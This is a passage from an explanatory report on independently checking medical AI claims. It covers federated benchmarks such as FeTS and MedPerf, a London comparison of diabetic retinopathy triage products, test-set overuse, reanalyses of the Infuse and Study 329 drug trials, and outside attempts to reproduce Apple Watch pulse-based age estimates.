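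The gain from adding software to a radiologist is less certain. The organisers combined the two by formula, and no radiologist saw a model's output before deciding. In Sweden two radiologists read each mammogram, and adding the software to their joint decision did not improve it. Luck may also have slightly inflated the American figures for the combined model, because the organisers chose the eight teams by their scores on the final test set and then scored the combination on that same set. This affects the Swedish figures less.

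The ban on viewing images also gave an advantage to developers who already had their own. The labels recorded only whether a woman had cancer, not where the tumour was. Schaffter and colleagues found that leading teams with outside images in which someone had marked the tumours did significantly better than teams without them. This advantage matters in a contest to build models, but much less when an investigator only wants to test a finished one.

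### The same test at many hospitals

A model that works on one hospital's patients may fail on another's. *OpenFL*, a 2022 paper about software for training models across hospitals, notes that competitions usually draw their images from a few institutions under very controlled conditions, so it is often unclear how well even the winners would work in practice. Federated evaluation addresses this by having many sites run the same test on their own records and send their scores to a coordinator.

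The largest published example is the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge of 2022. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 41 models on MRI scans of 2,625 patients from 32 institutions on six continents. Each model had to outline a glioblastoma (an aggressive brain tumour) and its inner regions. Five of the models were new entries. The other 36 came from an earlier competition, and six of them outranked every new one.

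The organisers compared each model's outline with an expert's using the Dice score. If A is the volume the model marks and B the volume the expert marks, the score is

2 × (volume in both A and B) / (A + B)

A score of 1 means the outlines match exactly, and 0 means they don't overlap. If the model and the expert each mark 10 cubic centimetres and agree on 9 of them, the score is 0.9.

When two experts outline the same tumour, their outlines score about 0.83 on average against each other. The winning model's median score was above 0.9 at most institutions, which looks better than human performance. The difference may be partly due to how the hospitals made their labels. The organisers asked hospitals that joined for this project to start from an outline drawn by existing AI models and have a specialist correct it. Models similar to those probably score higher against labels made this way,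 and many of the entries used the same designs.

The averages also hid failures. Scores fell at several institutions, and even the winning model did badly on some patients, including some at hospitals that had contributed training data. It sometimes labelled signs of another disease as swelling around the tumour, or missed a small second growth. *From task-specific AI to multimodal foundation models in PET/CT*, a 2026 review of a different kind of cancer scan, sensibly concludes that a challenge score is a benchmark under defined conditions and doesn't show that a model is ready for every clinic.

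#### Getting it to run

The hospitals ran the models through MedPerf, a free platform from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities. A MedPerf benchmark has separate containers for preparing the local data, running the model and calculating the scores. Each hospital downloads the containers, runs them on its own machines and sends back the results. A central server records who has tested what, but it holds no patient data.

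Installing the system at every site took several weeks. The organisers tried it at a few hospitals first and gave every site a reference model to run on practice cases and then on its own patients' data. Even so, different hospitals had different problems. The organisers could not log in to fix them, so they worked from error logs, emails and video calls. Some hospitals' IT departments did not allow the usual container format, and some of the older models would not run on certain graphics processors. Five institutions could run only some of the models, so the organisers left four of them out of the ranking.

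Computing was a minor expense by comparison, since one graphics processor could run all 41 models on data from 100 patients in 86 hours. A second test at the same hospitals should cost less because the software is already installed, although Zenk and colleagues warn that changes in staff or equipment could break it.

*Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (2023) also describes four pilot studies, on tasks that include outlining the pancreas and recognising the stages of an operation. The MedPerf team tested the platform in the cloud as well, partly to prepare for models that outsiders can reach only through a company's server, as with many large language models. To test such a model, a hospital normally has to send its patients' data to the company, which the method is meant to prevent. The company could instead install a private copy of the model on computers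 that the hospital controls.

#### Labels that nobody had checked

After the competition, 16 of the 32 institutions were able to share cases with the organisers. One organiser looked through 1,201 of them and found major errors in the labels of 125, or 10.4%. Some outlines were empty or very crude, and some scans were duplicates. In 43 cases the hospital had marked blood as active tumour. An earlier project had checked the labels for quality, but these errors remained.

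Leaving out the faulty cases did not change the results significantly, perhaps because the training data had some of the same faults. But the organisers could not check the other 16 institutions this way. If every institution had sent only scores, the organisers would not have known about any of the errors.

Zenk and colleagues suggest a way to find bad labels without opening every case. The fifth of cases where a leading model agreed least with the label contained 54% of the major errors. A hospital could run a good model and have a specialist re-examine the cases with the least agreement. It should also re-examine some cases where the model and the label agree, since correcting only the disagreements would gradually turn the labels into copies of the model's answers.

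### Eight of 25 companies

The two competitions mostly tested research models, while the London team tested products on the market or close to it. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues published the results in 2025 in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*. The team invited 25 companies that had, or might have had, European certification for such software, and eight took part.

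The paper names all 25 companies, including Google, which was among the 17 that did not take part. It doesn't give each company's reason, but Fajtl and colleagues report that some of those that withdrew were not confident their software would do well on these images, could not deliver it in time or had a product that did not give results specific to diabetic retinopathy. The products of the eight that took part may therefore be better than the market as a whole, so a buyer can't assume that an untested product would perform as well.

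The test covered 202,886 consecutive screening visits in 2021 and 2022, with about 1.2 million images. Rudnicka and colleagues had complete grades for 201,438 visits by 126,365 people. In 24,479 of these visits, the final human grade was serious enough for referral. The software would be used to clear low-risk patients so that human graders could concentrate on the rest.

| Product | Referable disease found | False alarms among people with no visible disease | Visits still needing a human |
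|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 61.4% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 26.4% | 48.5% |
| Eyecheckup AI | 95.8% | 50.6% | 64.9% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 13.2% | 34.1% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 38.9% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 8.6% | 28.3% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 4.3% | 22.8% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 18.2% | 32.7% |

All eight products found at least 95.8% of the most dangerous form, in which fragile new blood vessels grow in the eye. Most of the disease they missed was milder. Their makers had chosen very different trade-offs between missing disease and reducing graders' work. NEC's software missed very little but would leave graders with nearly three-quarters of their work. MONA's would remove more than three-quarters of the work but miss about one referable case in six. Six of the products also have a second setting, which raises fewer false alarms but finds less disease.

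At the settings in the table, some products were better than others at both finding disease and avoiding false alarms. EyeArt found more disease than Eyecheckup AI with about half the false alarms, and OphtAI did better than DRISTi on both measures. A buyer could not learn this from the companies' own studies, because each product was tested on different patients and against a different definition of success.

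*World-first platform for transparent, fair and equitable use of AI in healthcare*, an announcement from Moorfields Eye Hospital, one of the hospitals involved, says that the products "performed consistently well across different ethnicity groups". That is accurate for severe disease, but less so for referable disease as a whole. DRISTi detected 91.0% of referable disease in white patients and 83.9% in Black patients. It also raised more false alarms among white patients, so it may flag white people's eyes more readily. The researchers could see this only because the hospital had recorded ethnicity and let them link it to the software's results.

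A more senior grader rechecked every case in which the first grader saw any sign of retinopathy, but only 10% of the apparently healthy cases. Some of the software's false alarms may therefore be real disease that one person missed. A specialist could regrade a sample of them to estimate how many.

### Proving which software ran

In all these tests, the developer had to trust the people running its software, and the public had to trust that those people ran the version they named. Confidential computing can replace some of this trust with hardware. It uses processors that can seal off and encrypt an area of memory, so that even the machine's administrator can't read it.

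For example, a hospital and a developer agree on the model and the scoring program, and each calculates a digital fingerprint of the software, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The hospital's machine loads the software into the sealed area. The processor then measures what it has loaded and signs a statement of the fingerprint, called the attestation, with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The developer's computer checks the signature and the fingerprint, and only then sends the key that unlocks the model. The hospital does the same for its records. The model runs on the records inside the sealed area, and only the scores come out.

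An investigator who reads the attestation could confirm, without seeing the model, that the tested model is the one in the published paper or the one on sale. Confidentiality agreements can't provide this confirmation. The check works only if someone recorded the fingerprint of the published or marketed model.

The attestation does not verify the quality of the data. If a hospital feeds in 1,000 easy cases, or labels blood as tumour, the processor will still sign the result. The hospital could include a fingerprint of the dataset, which would show that two models were tested on identical cases, but not that the cases were real, typical or correctly labelled. Attestation would not have caught any of the labelling errors in the FeTS challenge. If the scoring program contains a mistake, the attestation proves only that the program ran as written.

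Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from the hardware's sealed areas by measuring tiny differences in timing or by attaching equipment to the machine. Everyone also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Still, for a hospital and a developer that already have a contract, running the model in a sealed area is probably safer than handing over an ordinary copy.

### How a hidden test set wears out

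Each score a data holder gives out reveals a little about the hidden cases. Suppose a test set has 1,000 cases and a model's true accuracy is 90%. Its score will depend partly on which patients happen to be in the set. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this chance variation, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095

or about 0.95 percentage points. One model is roughly as likely to score a little too high as a little too low. But suppose developers submit 100 models, all with a true accuracy of 90%, and their scores vary independently. The highest of 100 such scores will on average lie about 2.5 standard errors above the true value, so the winner will score about 92.4%. It is no better than the others, and on new patients it would probably fall back to 90%.

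| Equally good models submitted | Winner's expected excess, 1,000 cases | Winner's expected excess, 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 100 | 2.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 1.0 point |

Real models tend to fail on the same hard patients, so their scores are correlated and the excess is smaller. A correlation of 0.75 halves it.

A single developer who submits 100 versions gets the same advantage, and can increase it by making small changes to the model and keeping only those that raise the score. After enough attempts, the model fits the peculiarities of those 1,000 patients, even though the developer has never seen their data.

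The simplest remedy is to limit the number of attempts. DREAM scored at most nine per team on its leaderboard. With 126 teams, that still allowed up to 1,134 scores, so it was just as important that the organisers ranked the teams on separate data. They also tested the 20 best models on the Swedish records, where the order was almost the same (a correlation of 0.98). This would be very unlikely if the American ranking were due to luck.

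Data holders can also give out less information. If they round scores to the nearest whole point, a developer can't tell whether a small change helped. They can withhold a new score unless it beats the developer's previous best by a set margin. The London team gave companies no human grades to tune against and had so many cases that chance could shift the overall detection rates by only a fraction of a point. Publishing the number of attempts behind each result would let readers judge how much of it might be luck.

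None of these measures lets a test set be reused indefinitely. The FeTS organisers are keeping the labels for their central test cases secret so that they can use the cases in future competitions, but each competition will make them a little less useful as a test. Eventually the data holder needs cases from new patients, which is the most reliable remedy and usually the most expensive, because someone has to label every new case.

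### A permanent public evaluator

The tests so far have been separate projects, each with its own funding and setup. Karpurapu and colleagues want a permanent system, modelled on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers of face-recognition software send NIST their programs, and NIST runs them on images the developers don't have and publishes the results by name. NIST has also tested software that recognises speakers' voices since 1996.

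Karpurapu and colleagues' own work on Apple's watch shows why this would be useful. Apple has not released its model, so they had to train different networks on recordings from a different device. Those networks did much worse than Apple's published figure, but readers could not tell whether Apple had made a mistake or had a better model and better data. An evaluator with its own hidden recordings could run Apple's model on them.

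Karpurapu and colleagues suggest that NIST, the US Food and Drug Administration or an independent consortium could serve as the evaluator. Evaluation would begin with a few common, deadly conditions, such as irregular heartbeat and breast cancer, for which hospitals or devices already collect suitable data. The evaluator would publish scores for different groups of patients and renew its test data regularly. They also propose a service that would let people upload their own recordings to find out which company's watch works best for them.

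Medical AI is harder to test than face recognition. Establishing whether two photographs show the same person is fairly easy, but a breast-cancer label may require a biopsy or years of follow-up. Scanners and treatments also change, so old cases become less typical of new patients. Each disease needs its own test set and someone to fund it.

Getting companies to take part may be harder still. The London team offered a free test with technical help, but 17 of 25 companies did not take part. Publishing the names of those companies puts some pressure on them, but a company with a mediocre product may prefer that to being ranked last. More would probably join if health services refused to buy untested software. *Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening* (Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues, 2025) sets out how the UK National Screening Committee will consider evidence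 on these products. Several of the London researchers co-wrote it.

The London team wants to expand its platform from one screening programme to the whole country. In the Moorfields announcement, Rudnicka describes a central service that would host approved products, analyse images from every screening centre and return the results to patients' records. Fajtl and colleagues think a cloud-based secure environment would have avoided many of their installation problems. A national service would make repeat tests much easier, because the software and the images would already be in the same place. But an organisation that runs a product every day has a reason to play down its faults, so somebody else should do the testing or at least check it.

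India has launched a national platform called BODH for benchmarking health AI. Whether such a platform can replace an independent investigator depends largely on its rules. It should have outsiders check a sample of its labels, limit how often a company can submit a product, and publish every result under the product's name. Most importantly, it should not let a company withdraw after seeing its score.

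## What reanalysis under controlled access found in drug trials

Drug and device companies have let outsiders analyse restricted trial data for more than a decade. This is the closest precedent for checking a private AI study, because in both cases a company often owns the confidential records and profits from a good result.

The comparison between drug trials and medical AI studies has limits. In a randomised trial, chance decides which treatment each patient gets, researchers write a plan, called a protocol, before they see any results, and staff fill in forms on each patient specifically for the study. Most AI studies use records that hospitals collected for other purposes. However, AI studies produce a trained model, which an investigator can run again.

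### Medtronic's bone protein

Surgeons treat some back problems by fusing vertebrae, traditionally with bone from the patient's own hip. The American company Medtronic sold an alternative called Infuse, which contains rhBMP-2, a manufactured protein that makes bone grow. According to *A Narrative Review on Recombinant Human Bone Morphogenetic Protein 2*, studies from 2006 onwards described side effects that earlier ones had not reported. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned of life-threatening complications when surgeons used the product in the neck, and in 2011 a critical review put complication rates at 20 to 70%. Staff of a US Senate committee found that Medtronic had been heavily involved in drafting and editing journal articles by its physician consultants.

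In August 2011 Medtronic agreed to give its data to the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project, which arranges independent analyses of company trials. Low, Ross and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of two independent systematic reviews of trials*, describe what happened next. YODA invited proposals and chose two experienced teams, one at the University of York in England and the other at Oregon Health & Science University. It gave them the same questions, funding and materials:

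- de-identified records of 2,091 patients from 17 trials
- the protocols, and dictionaries explaining each variable
- Medtronic's internal summaries and short histories of patients who had medical problems
- 1,229 reports of problems that the FDA had received.

The teams worked separately and sent any questions for Medtronic through a YODA coordinator. YODA's reviewers and a Medtronic representative could comment on the drafts. The data arrived in December 2011 and both teams published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* on 18 June 2013, so the work took specialists 18 months even with funding and the company's cooperation.

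Both teams combined the results of several trials in a meta-analysis. York pooled all types of operation, while Oregon analysed operations from the front and from the back separately because their risks differ. In the table, a relative risk of 1.14 means the outcome was 14% more common with the protein than without it. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and a range that includes 1 is compatible with no difference.

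| Outcome | York | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Bones fused at 24 months | 1.14 (1.03–1.25) | Front: 1.05 (0.88–1.24); back: 1.16 (0.96–1.41) |
| Cancer within 24 months | Not reported | 3.45 (1.98–6.00) |
| Cancer within 48 months | 1.98 (0.86–4.54) | 1.82 (0.84–3.95) |

The York team concluded that the protein helped bones to fuse, and the Oregon team found no consistent difference. But Oregon's estimate for operations from the back was slightly higher than York's overall figure, with a wider range because it came from 637 patients instead of 1,078. The teams disagreed mainly about whether to pool the operations, and either choice is defensible.

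Cancer was rare in both groups and took many forms, so both teams drew cautious conclusions about it. They also agreed that patients gained little. The York team called the reduction in pain clinically insignificant and found more pain soon after surgery. The Oregon team saw no proven advantage over a bone graft and found it hard to identify who should receive the product. It also concluded that the early journal articles had misrepresented the benefits and harms, partly through selective reporting.

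If YODA had hired only one team, readers might have mistaken a result of that team's method for a fact about the protein. Some made this mistake even with two teams. *A Narrative Review on Recombinant Human Bone Morphogenetic Protein 2*, for example, summarises both analyses as finding no significant difference in fusion, which is true only of Oregon's.

### Study 329

The drug company SmithKline Beecham, now part of GSK, ran Study 329 in the 1990s to test the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents. Doctors at 12 North American centres randomly assigned 275 patients aged 12 to 18 to eight weeks of paroxetine, the older drug imipramine, or a placebo. The psychiatrist Martin Keller and his co-authors reported in 2001 that paroxetine was effective and safe. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting paroxetine for adolescents and helping to produce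 a misleading article about the trial, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025).

In 2013, researchers started Restoring Invisible and Abandoned Trials (RIAT). They asked companies to correct misreported trials and encouraged outsiders to do it if the companies would not. GSK showed no sign of correcting Study 329 and said that the article about it reflected its authors' "honestly-held views". Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) then reanalysed the trial in *Restoring Study 329*, using a plan that GSK had approved.

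#### A thousand hours at the periscope

GSK had already published the protocol and its final report on the trial. It provided the individual patients' data through a remote desktop, which let the reanalysis team work with the data on a computer that someone else controlled. The team needed several spreadsheets open at once but had only one cramped screen, which they nicknamed "the periscope".

After long negotiations, GSK added about 77,000 pages of case report forms, the original records doctors filled in for each patient. Le Noury and colleagues could view only one page at a time and could not print, annotate or sort the forms, so in practice one person had to do nearly all the reading. She needed about a thousand hours for a third of the patients. The team had no grant, and at that rate the whole set would have taken a year and a half of full-time work.

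They therefore read the forms of only 93 patients: 85 who had dropped out and eight others who had become suicidal. At least 1,000 pages were missing. One patient's file contained a sheet stating that pages 114 to 223 were absent, without giving a reason.

#### What changed

| | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in depression score | 10.7 points | 9.0 | 9.1 |
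| Patients who responded to treatment | 66.7% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Adverse events, 2001 article | 265 | 340 | 207 |
| Adverse events, reanalysis | 481 | 552 | 330 |
| Suicidal or self-harming patients, 2001 article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Suicidal or self-harming patients, company report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Suicidal or self-harming patients, reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

The protocol counted a four-point difference in depression score as large enough to matter to patients. Scores improved by 1.6 points more on paroxetine than on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Le Noury and colleagues found no significant benefit on any measure in the protocol.

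Their figures for the drug's benefits matched those in the company's report. The 2001 article had reached a happier conclusion by relying on four measures that were not in the protocol, the only ones that came out significant. Jureidini, Healy and colleagues (2016), in *Study 329*, a reply from the reanalysis team to its critics, count 19 measures that the original researchers added to the protocol's eight. If a drug does nothing and researchers test it on 27 independent measures, the chance that at least one looks significant at the usual 5% level is

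1 − 0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.75

Measures of depression overlap, so the real chance was lower, but it was still far above 5%. An investigator who only reproduced the 2001 analysis would probably have got the published numbers and found nothing wrong. She would have needed the protocol to see that the researchers had changed what they were measuring.

The figures on harm changed for several reasons. SmithKline Beecham had used its own coding system to classify suicidal thoughts and acts as "emotional lability". The 2001 article left out events that affected fewer than 5% of patients and counted psychiatric problems together with headaches and dizziness, which were common in every group. Le Noury and colleagues recoded the doctors' own words with MedDRA, now the standard dictionary, without knowing which drug each patient had taken. They counted 103 psychiatric events on paroxetine and 24 on placebo.

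Some of the increase came from counting events that occurred while patients were reducing their doses, which the company had assigned to a later phase of the trial. The case report forms also contained events that nobody had copied into the company's lists. For the 31 paroxetine patients whose forms the team read, the forms recorded 159 events and the lists 136. However, the 11 suicidal or self-harming patients came from the company report, and anyone could have found them in its public appendices without controlled access.

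#### The original authors' objections

Nine of the original authors wrote to the press when the reanalysis appeared. David Healy, a psychiatrist on the reanalysis team, published their letter with a response in *Study 329* (Healy, 2015).

The nine said that they, not the company, had chosen the extra measures before anyone knew which patients were on which drug. Specialists had come to think that the main depression scale worked poorly for young people. They also pointed out that their article had reported the negative results. In their view, the disagreement about benefit came entirely from the reanalysis team's "arbitrary dismissal" of the extra measures.

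Jureidini and colleagues replied that neither GSK nor the original authors had ever produced the plan that supposedly listed the new measures, despite repeated requests. Two of the new measures came from the same scale that the authors now criticised, and the four that reached significance did so only in the final week. Healy added that GSK had described the study to the FDA as negative in 2002. The original authors may be telling the truth about the timing, and a dated document would settle the matter. Even if they produced one, paroxetine would still have failed on both of the trial's main measures.

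The nine made a stronger criticism about harm, objecting that the reanalysis required statistical proof of benefit but included no statistical tests on harm. Healy answered that harm is never a trial's main outcome and that no randomised trial is designed to detect it adequately, so a harm that misses statistical significance may still be real. He is right, but a test would still have been informative. By Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as 11 patients against 2 about once in 50 trials, and a gap as wide as the original article's 5 against 1 about once in five. The count of 11 depends on some judgements, and Le Noury and colleagues name three patients whom others might classify differently.

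The nine also complained that the newer coding dictionary had not been available to them. That excuses some of the differences in classification, but the doctors' descriptions of suicidal behaviour were in the records all along.

Jureidini and colleagues also faced a charge of bias. Healy had been an expert witness for people suing GSK over paroxetine, and a law firm had paid Jon Jureidini to analyze company documents in a case about Study 329. Both declared this in the paper, but they would not count as strictly independent investigators because they had a stake in the result. To limit their own bias, the team followed the company's protocol, recorded each step in a 61-page audit and published its detailed tables and code. A ban on investigators with any stake would have excluded people who were willing to do this work without a grant, so open data and an open audit may be a better safeguard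 for a check like this one.

#### Ten more years

The journal did not correct the original article after the reanalysis was published. Ten years later, on 30 September 2025, it attached an expression of concern, a notice warning readers of possible problems, but did not state what the concerns were. A lawyer had sued the journal's owner and publisher three weeks earlier. A judge later dismissed the lawsuit, and the journal had still not finished its review when Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) appeared in April. A scheme for verifying AI studies would need to settle in advance what a journal must do when a study fails the check, and how quickly.

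### How often a second look changes the answer

Critics chose Study 329 and Infuse because they already suspected a problem, so neither case shows how often trials in general are wrong. Ebrahim, Sohani and colleagues searched the literature for published reanalyses and found 37 (*Reanalyses of Randomized Clinical Trial Data*, 2014). Thirteen (35%) led to a different interpretation from the original article, usually about which patients to treat. Nine of those 13 indicated that more patients should get the treatment.

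Only five of the 37 reanalyses had entirely independent authors. The others are still useful, but researchers who reanalyze their own trial may be looking for a benefit they missed the first time. The 35% figure is also a poor guide to trials in general, because a reanalysis that changes nothing is harder to publish.

In a 2018 study, Florian Naudet and colleagues requested the data behind 37 randomised trials in *The BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine*, two journals that require authors to share data. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a 2025 review, reports that they obtained data for 17 trials, fewer than half, and reproduced the results of 14, with substantial effort and help from the authors.

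A later project, *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency*, tried the same with 62 trials that companies had used to support their drugs in Europe. The researchers could get data for only ten, but they reproduced the main conclusions of all ten. They also compared each trial with its protocol and found no change to its main measure. They found one case of spin, in a trial of esketamine for depression. The trial was supposed to test a lower dose only if the higher dose worked. The higher dose failed, but the article presented the lower dose's results anyway.

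| Project | Trials | Data obtained | Results reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naudet and colleagues, 2018 | 37 | 17 (46%) | 14 of 17 |
| *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* | 62 | 10 (16%) | 10 of 10 |

These results are reassuring about the arithmetic in trials whose authors share their data. They provide little evidence about the 72 trials whose data the researchers could not get, and companies with something to hide are presumably less likely to cooperate. Studies of existing hospital records, which are closer to most AI research, may do worse when reanalyzed, as Ogunsola and colleagues found when they repeated analyses of a surgical registry.

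Even less data is shared in journals that only require a statement about sharing. Danchev, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Data Sharing*, examined 487 trials in three leading medical journals. Researchers on 334 of the trials declared that they would share data, but only two of these trials had de-identified patient records on a journal's website. That count understates access, since many trials offer data through controlled platforms instead.

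### Who uses the platforms

Companies now handle many requests through shared platforms, so investigators don't have to negotiate with each company from scratch. Vivli (2026), a non-profit platform, lists 8,711 studies from 59 contributors. By 1 October 2026 it had received 2,233 requests. It had approved 1,054 and denied 281, an approval rate of 79% among requests that got a decision. Researchers had withdrawn another 865. Vivli does not publish their reasons with these figures, but some may have given up because of delays or conditions, so the approval rate probably overstates how easy it is to get access.

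Controlled access supports plenty of research. Vivli counts 646 publications from shared data. YODA, which has grown from the Medtronic case into a permanent service, offers data from more than 500 trials and has produced 215 publications from 166 projects, according to Yale School of Public Health's *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)*.

Very little of the reanalysis done under controlled access seems to be verification. An early study by the Duke Clinical Research Institute, reported in Applied Clinical Trials, covered YODA and two other platforms, which together held data from more than 3,000 trials. Researchers had requested data from only 15.5% of the trials, and most proposals were to study new questions, such as which patients respond best to a treatment. Vivli's figures do not separate checks on old results from new research, so they don't show whether this has changed. A platform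 could easily include the purpose of each request in its statistics.

This pattern is a reason to doubt that investigators will check AI studies simply because they can get the data. The Medtronic reviews were an exception because somebody commissioned and paid for them.

### What an AI study lacks, and what it adds

The successful checks depended on a full protocol, raw patient records, freedom to publish and enough paid time. The reanalysis of Study 329 had the first three, but the lack of funding is one reason two-thirds of the case report forms remain unread. For an AI study, the contract and sponsor can provide freedom to publish and funding, though few do. A full protocol and raw patient records are usually harder to supply.

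| | Drug trial | Typical AI study on hospital records |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Protocol written before the trial starts | Often none, or written after the data already exist |
| List of who belongs in the data | Everyone assigned to a treatment | Whoever passed the researchers' selection steps |
| Raw records | Forms designed for the trial | Notes, scans and billing codes from ordinary care |
| Code | Helpful, but statisticians can often rewrite it from the protocol | Usually essential |
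| Product under test | Nobody can repeat the treatment on the same patients | Anyone with access can run the model on the same cases |

The lack of a protocol matters most. AI researchers can try several definitions of a disease, several thresholds and many models on the same records, then report the best combination. Le Noury and colleagues caught Study 329 switching outcomes, but an investigator cannot catch a switch if the researchers never wrote down which result they meant to report. Researchers can solve this easily by registering a dated plan before they open the test set.

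Missing patients are also easier to notice in a drug trial than in an AI study. Study 329 assigned 275 adolescents to treatment, so an investigator knows there should be 275 files. An AI study that reports on 2,000 scans may have started with more. Unless the hospital recorded each exclusion, the investigator has to reconstruct the selection from its archive.

The code can make up for some of this. *The academic impact of Open Science* reports that researchers reproduce far more results when authors share code as well as data. A log of test runs, like the one OpenSAFELY keeps, could also show how many models an AI team tried, even without a protocol. For Study 329, nobody could produce an equivalent record of when the new measures were introduced.

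An investigator with a preserved copy of an AI model can rerun it on the original scans as often as she likes to check the reported results, even if the company has since replaced the product. Drug researchers have no such check, because they can't give the 275 adolescents paroxetine a second time to see whether the doctors recorded its effects correctly.

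## Testing a claim on other patients when the original data stay closed

Researchers who can't get a study's original data can still test its claim on other patients. If a hospital already uses the AI product the study evaluated, researchers can compare the product's predictions with what happened to that hospital's patients. If the developer has not released the product, they can rebuild it from the published description and train it on data they already hold. Neither approach requires the developer's permission, but when their results differ from the published ones, it can be hard to work out why.

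### What a mismatch can mean

Suppose a company reports that its model estimates people's ages with an average error of three years, but outsiders who rebuild it get an average error of five. The company may have made a mistake, such as data leakage. The outsiders' patients or devices may differ from the company's. Or the outsiders may have rebuilt the model badly, perhaps because the article left out settings they needed.

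A model can perform poorly on new patients even if nobody made a mistake. Brag (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source PPG Foundation Models for Biological Age Prediction*, took a model that other researchers had trained to estimate age from the finger pulses of 212,231 UK Biobank volunteers, and ran it on 906 surgical patients in Seoul. Its estimates were off by 11.5 years on average, compared with 11.9 years for guessing the same age for everyone. The patients were between 18 and 92, but the model estimated that they were all between 38 and 67. The volunteers had been awake and mostly healthy, while the patients were under anaesthetic and often on drugs that alter blood flow. The result is a strong reason not to use this model in an operating theatre, but it is little evidence of whether the model was accurate on the volunteers.

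If outsiders test the actual product on their own patients and get a different result, a faulty rebuild can't be the reason, but a difference between patients still can. A rebuild is most informative when it succeeds. If outsiders write their own code, use their own patients and reach the same accuracy, the original result is unlikely to be due to a coding mistake, because their code would not normally contain the same mistake.

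### Apple's claim to read age from the pulse

The Apple Watch shines green light into the wrist and measures how much comes back, which rises and falls with each heartbeat. Arteries stiffen with age, changing the shape of the pulse, so a model can estimate a person's age from the signal. Apple's researchers say their model does this remarkably well.

Apple researchers first made the claim in *Large-scale Training of Foundation Models for Wearable Biosignals* (Abbaspourazad, Elachqar and colleagues, 2023), using data from 141,207 people in the Apple Heart and Movement Study, whose participants share data from their own watches. In *Beyond Sensor Data*, Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025) then reported a smaller error, and reduced it further by adding behavioural data such as step counts and walking speed. In a third Apple paper, Andrew Miller and colleagues (2025) called their age estimate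 PpgAge. According to the European Society of Cardiology's *Mind the age gap with your smartwatch*, people whose PpgAge was higher than their real age were more likely to develop heart disease and diabetes, so doctors might one day use the gap as a warning sign.

| Apple paper | What the model used | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Abbaspourazad and colleagues | Pulse | 3.19 years |
| Erturk and colleagues | Pulse | 2.89 years |
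| Erturk and colleagues | Pulse and behaviour | 2.46 years |
| Miller and colleagues, healthy people | Pulse | 2.43 years |
| Miller and colleagues, everyone | Pulse | about 3.2 years |

Karpurapu and colleagues, at Duke and Emory universities, found these figures hard to believe. Other groups' age estimates from pulse signals had been off by seven to ten years, and even a well-known method based on chemical changes to DNA is off by about 3.6 years. They could test the claim about age, but no suitable public data exist for testing Apple's more important claim, that the watch detects an irregular heartbeat called atrial fibrillation.

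#### What the Duke and Emory team found

UK Biobank had recorded finger pulses from 170,624 people, most of them aged 40 to 70. The team started with a simple measure called the arterial stiffness index. Each heartbeat produces a first peak in the signal and then a second, as the pulse wave reflects back from the lower body. The index is

height / time between the two peaks

and it rises as arteries stiffen, because the wave travels faster. The median went from about 7.3 metres per second at age 40 to 9.9 at age 70. But people of the same age varied enormously. A quarter of 40-year-olds had an index above 8.8, which is higher than the median for 50-year-olds.

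The team then trained two neural networks on the pulses themselves: SMoLK, a small one suitable for watches, and a ResNet, a larger, widely used design.

| Method | Average error | Improvement on guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the average age for everyone | 6.98 years | |
| Stiffness index, straight line | 6.85 years | 2% |
| Stiffness index, flexible curve | 6.78 years | 3% |
| SMoLK | 5.97 years | 14% |
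| ResNet | 5.24 years | 25% |

Karpurapu and colleagues conclude that their results are "only marginally better than predicting mean age". That is a fair description of the stiffness index, but not of the ResNet, which cut the error by a quarter. However, the ResNet's error of 5.24 is still well above 3.19.

#### Whether the differences explain the gap

The team acknowledges several differences between its data and Apple's, two of which probably don't help Apple. A finger usually gives a cleaner signal than a wrist. *Vascular age estimation using a consumer wearable sleep tracker* recorded 160 people with two devices on the same night, and its model was wrong by 6.28 years with a fingertip sensor and 7.25 with a ring. UK Biobank's narrower age range also makes a low error easier to reach. Guessing the midpoint for everyone is wrong by 7.5 years on average if ages are spread evenly from 40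 to 70, and by 15.5 if they are spread evenly from 18 to 80. Apple's model might benefit from including younger people if the pulse changes faster in early adulthood, but its task is harder overall.

The amount of recording is a much more serious difference. UK Biobank kept one averaged pulse per person, taken from 10 to 15 seconds of signal. Abbaspourazad and colleagues had about 140 one-minute recordings per person, spread over an average of 93 days, and combined them before estimating age. Averaging the pulse also removes its rhythm. According to Brag, Apple's researchers estimated age with an error of 6.1 years from heart rate and its variation alone, so the Duke and Emory networks lacked information that helps estimate age even without the shape of the pulse.

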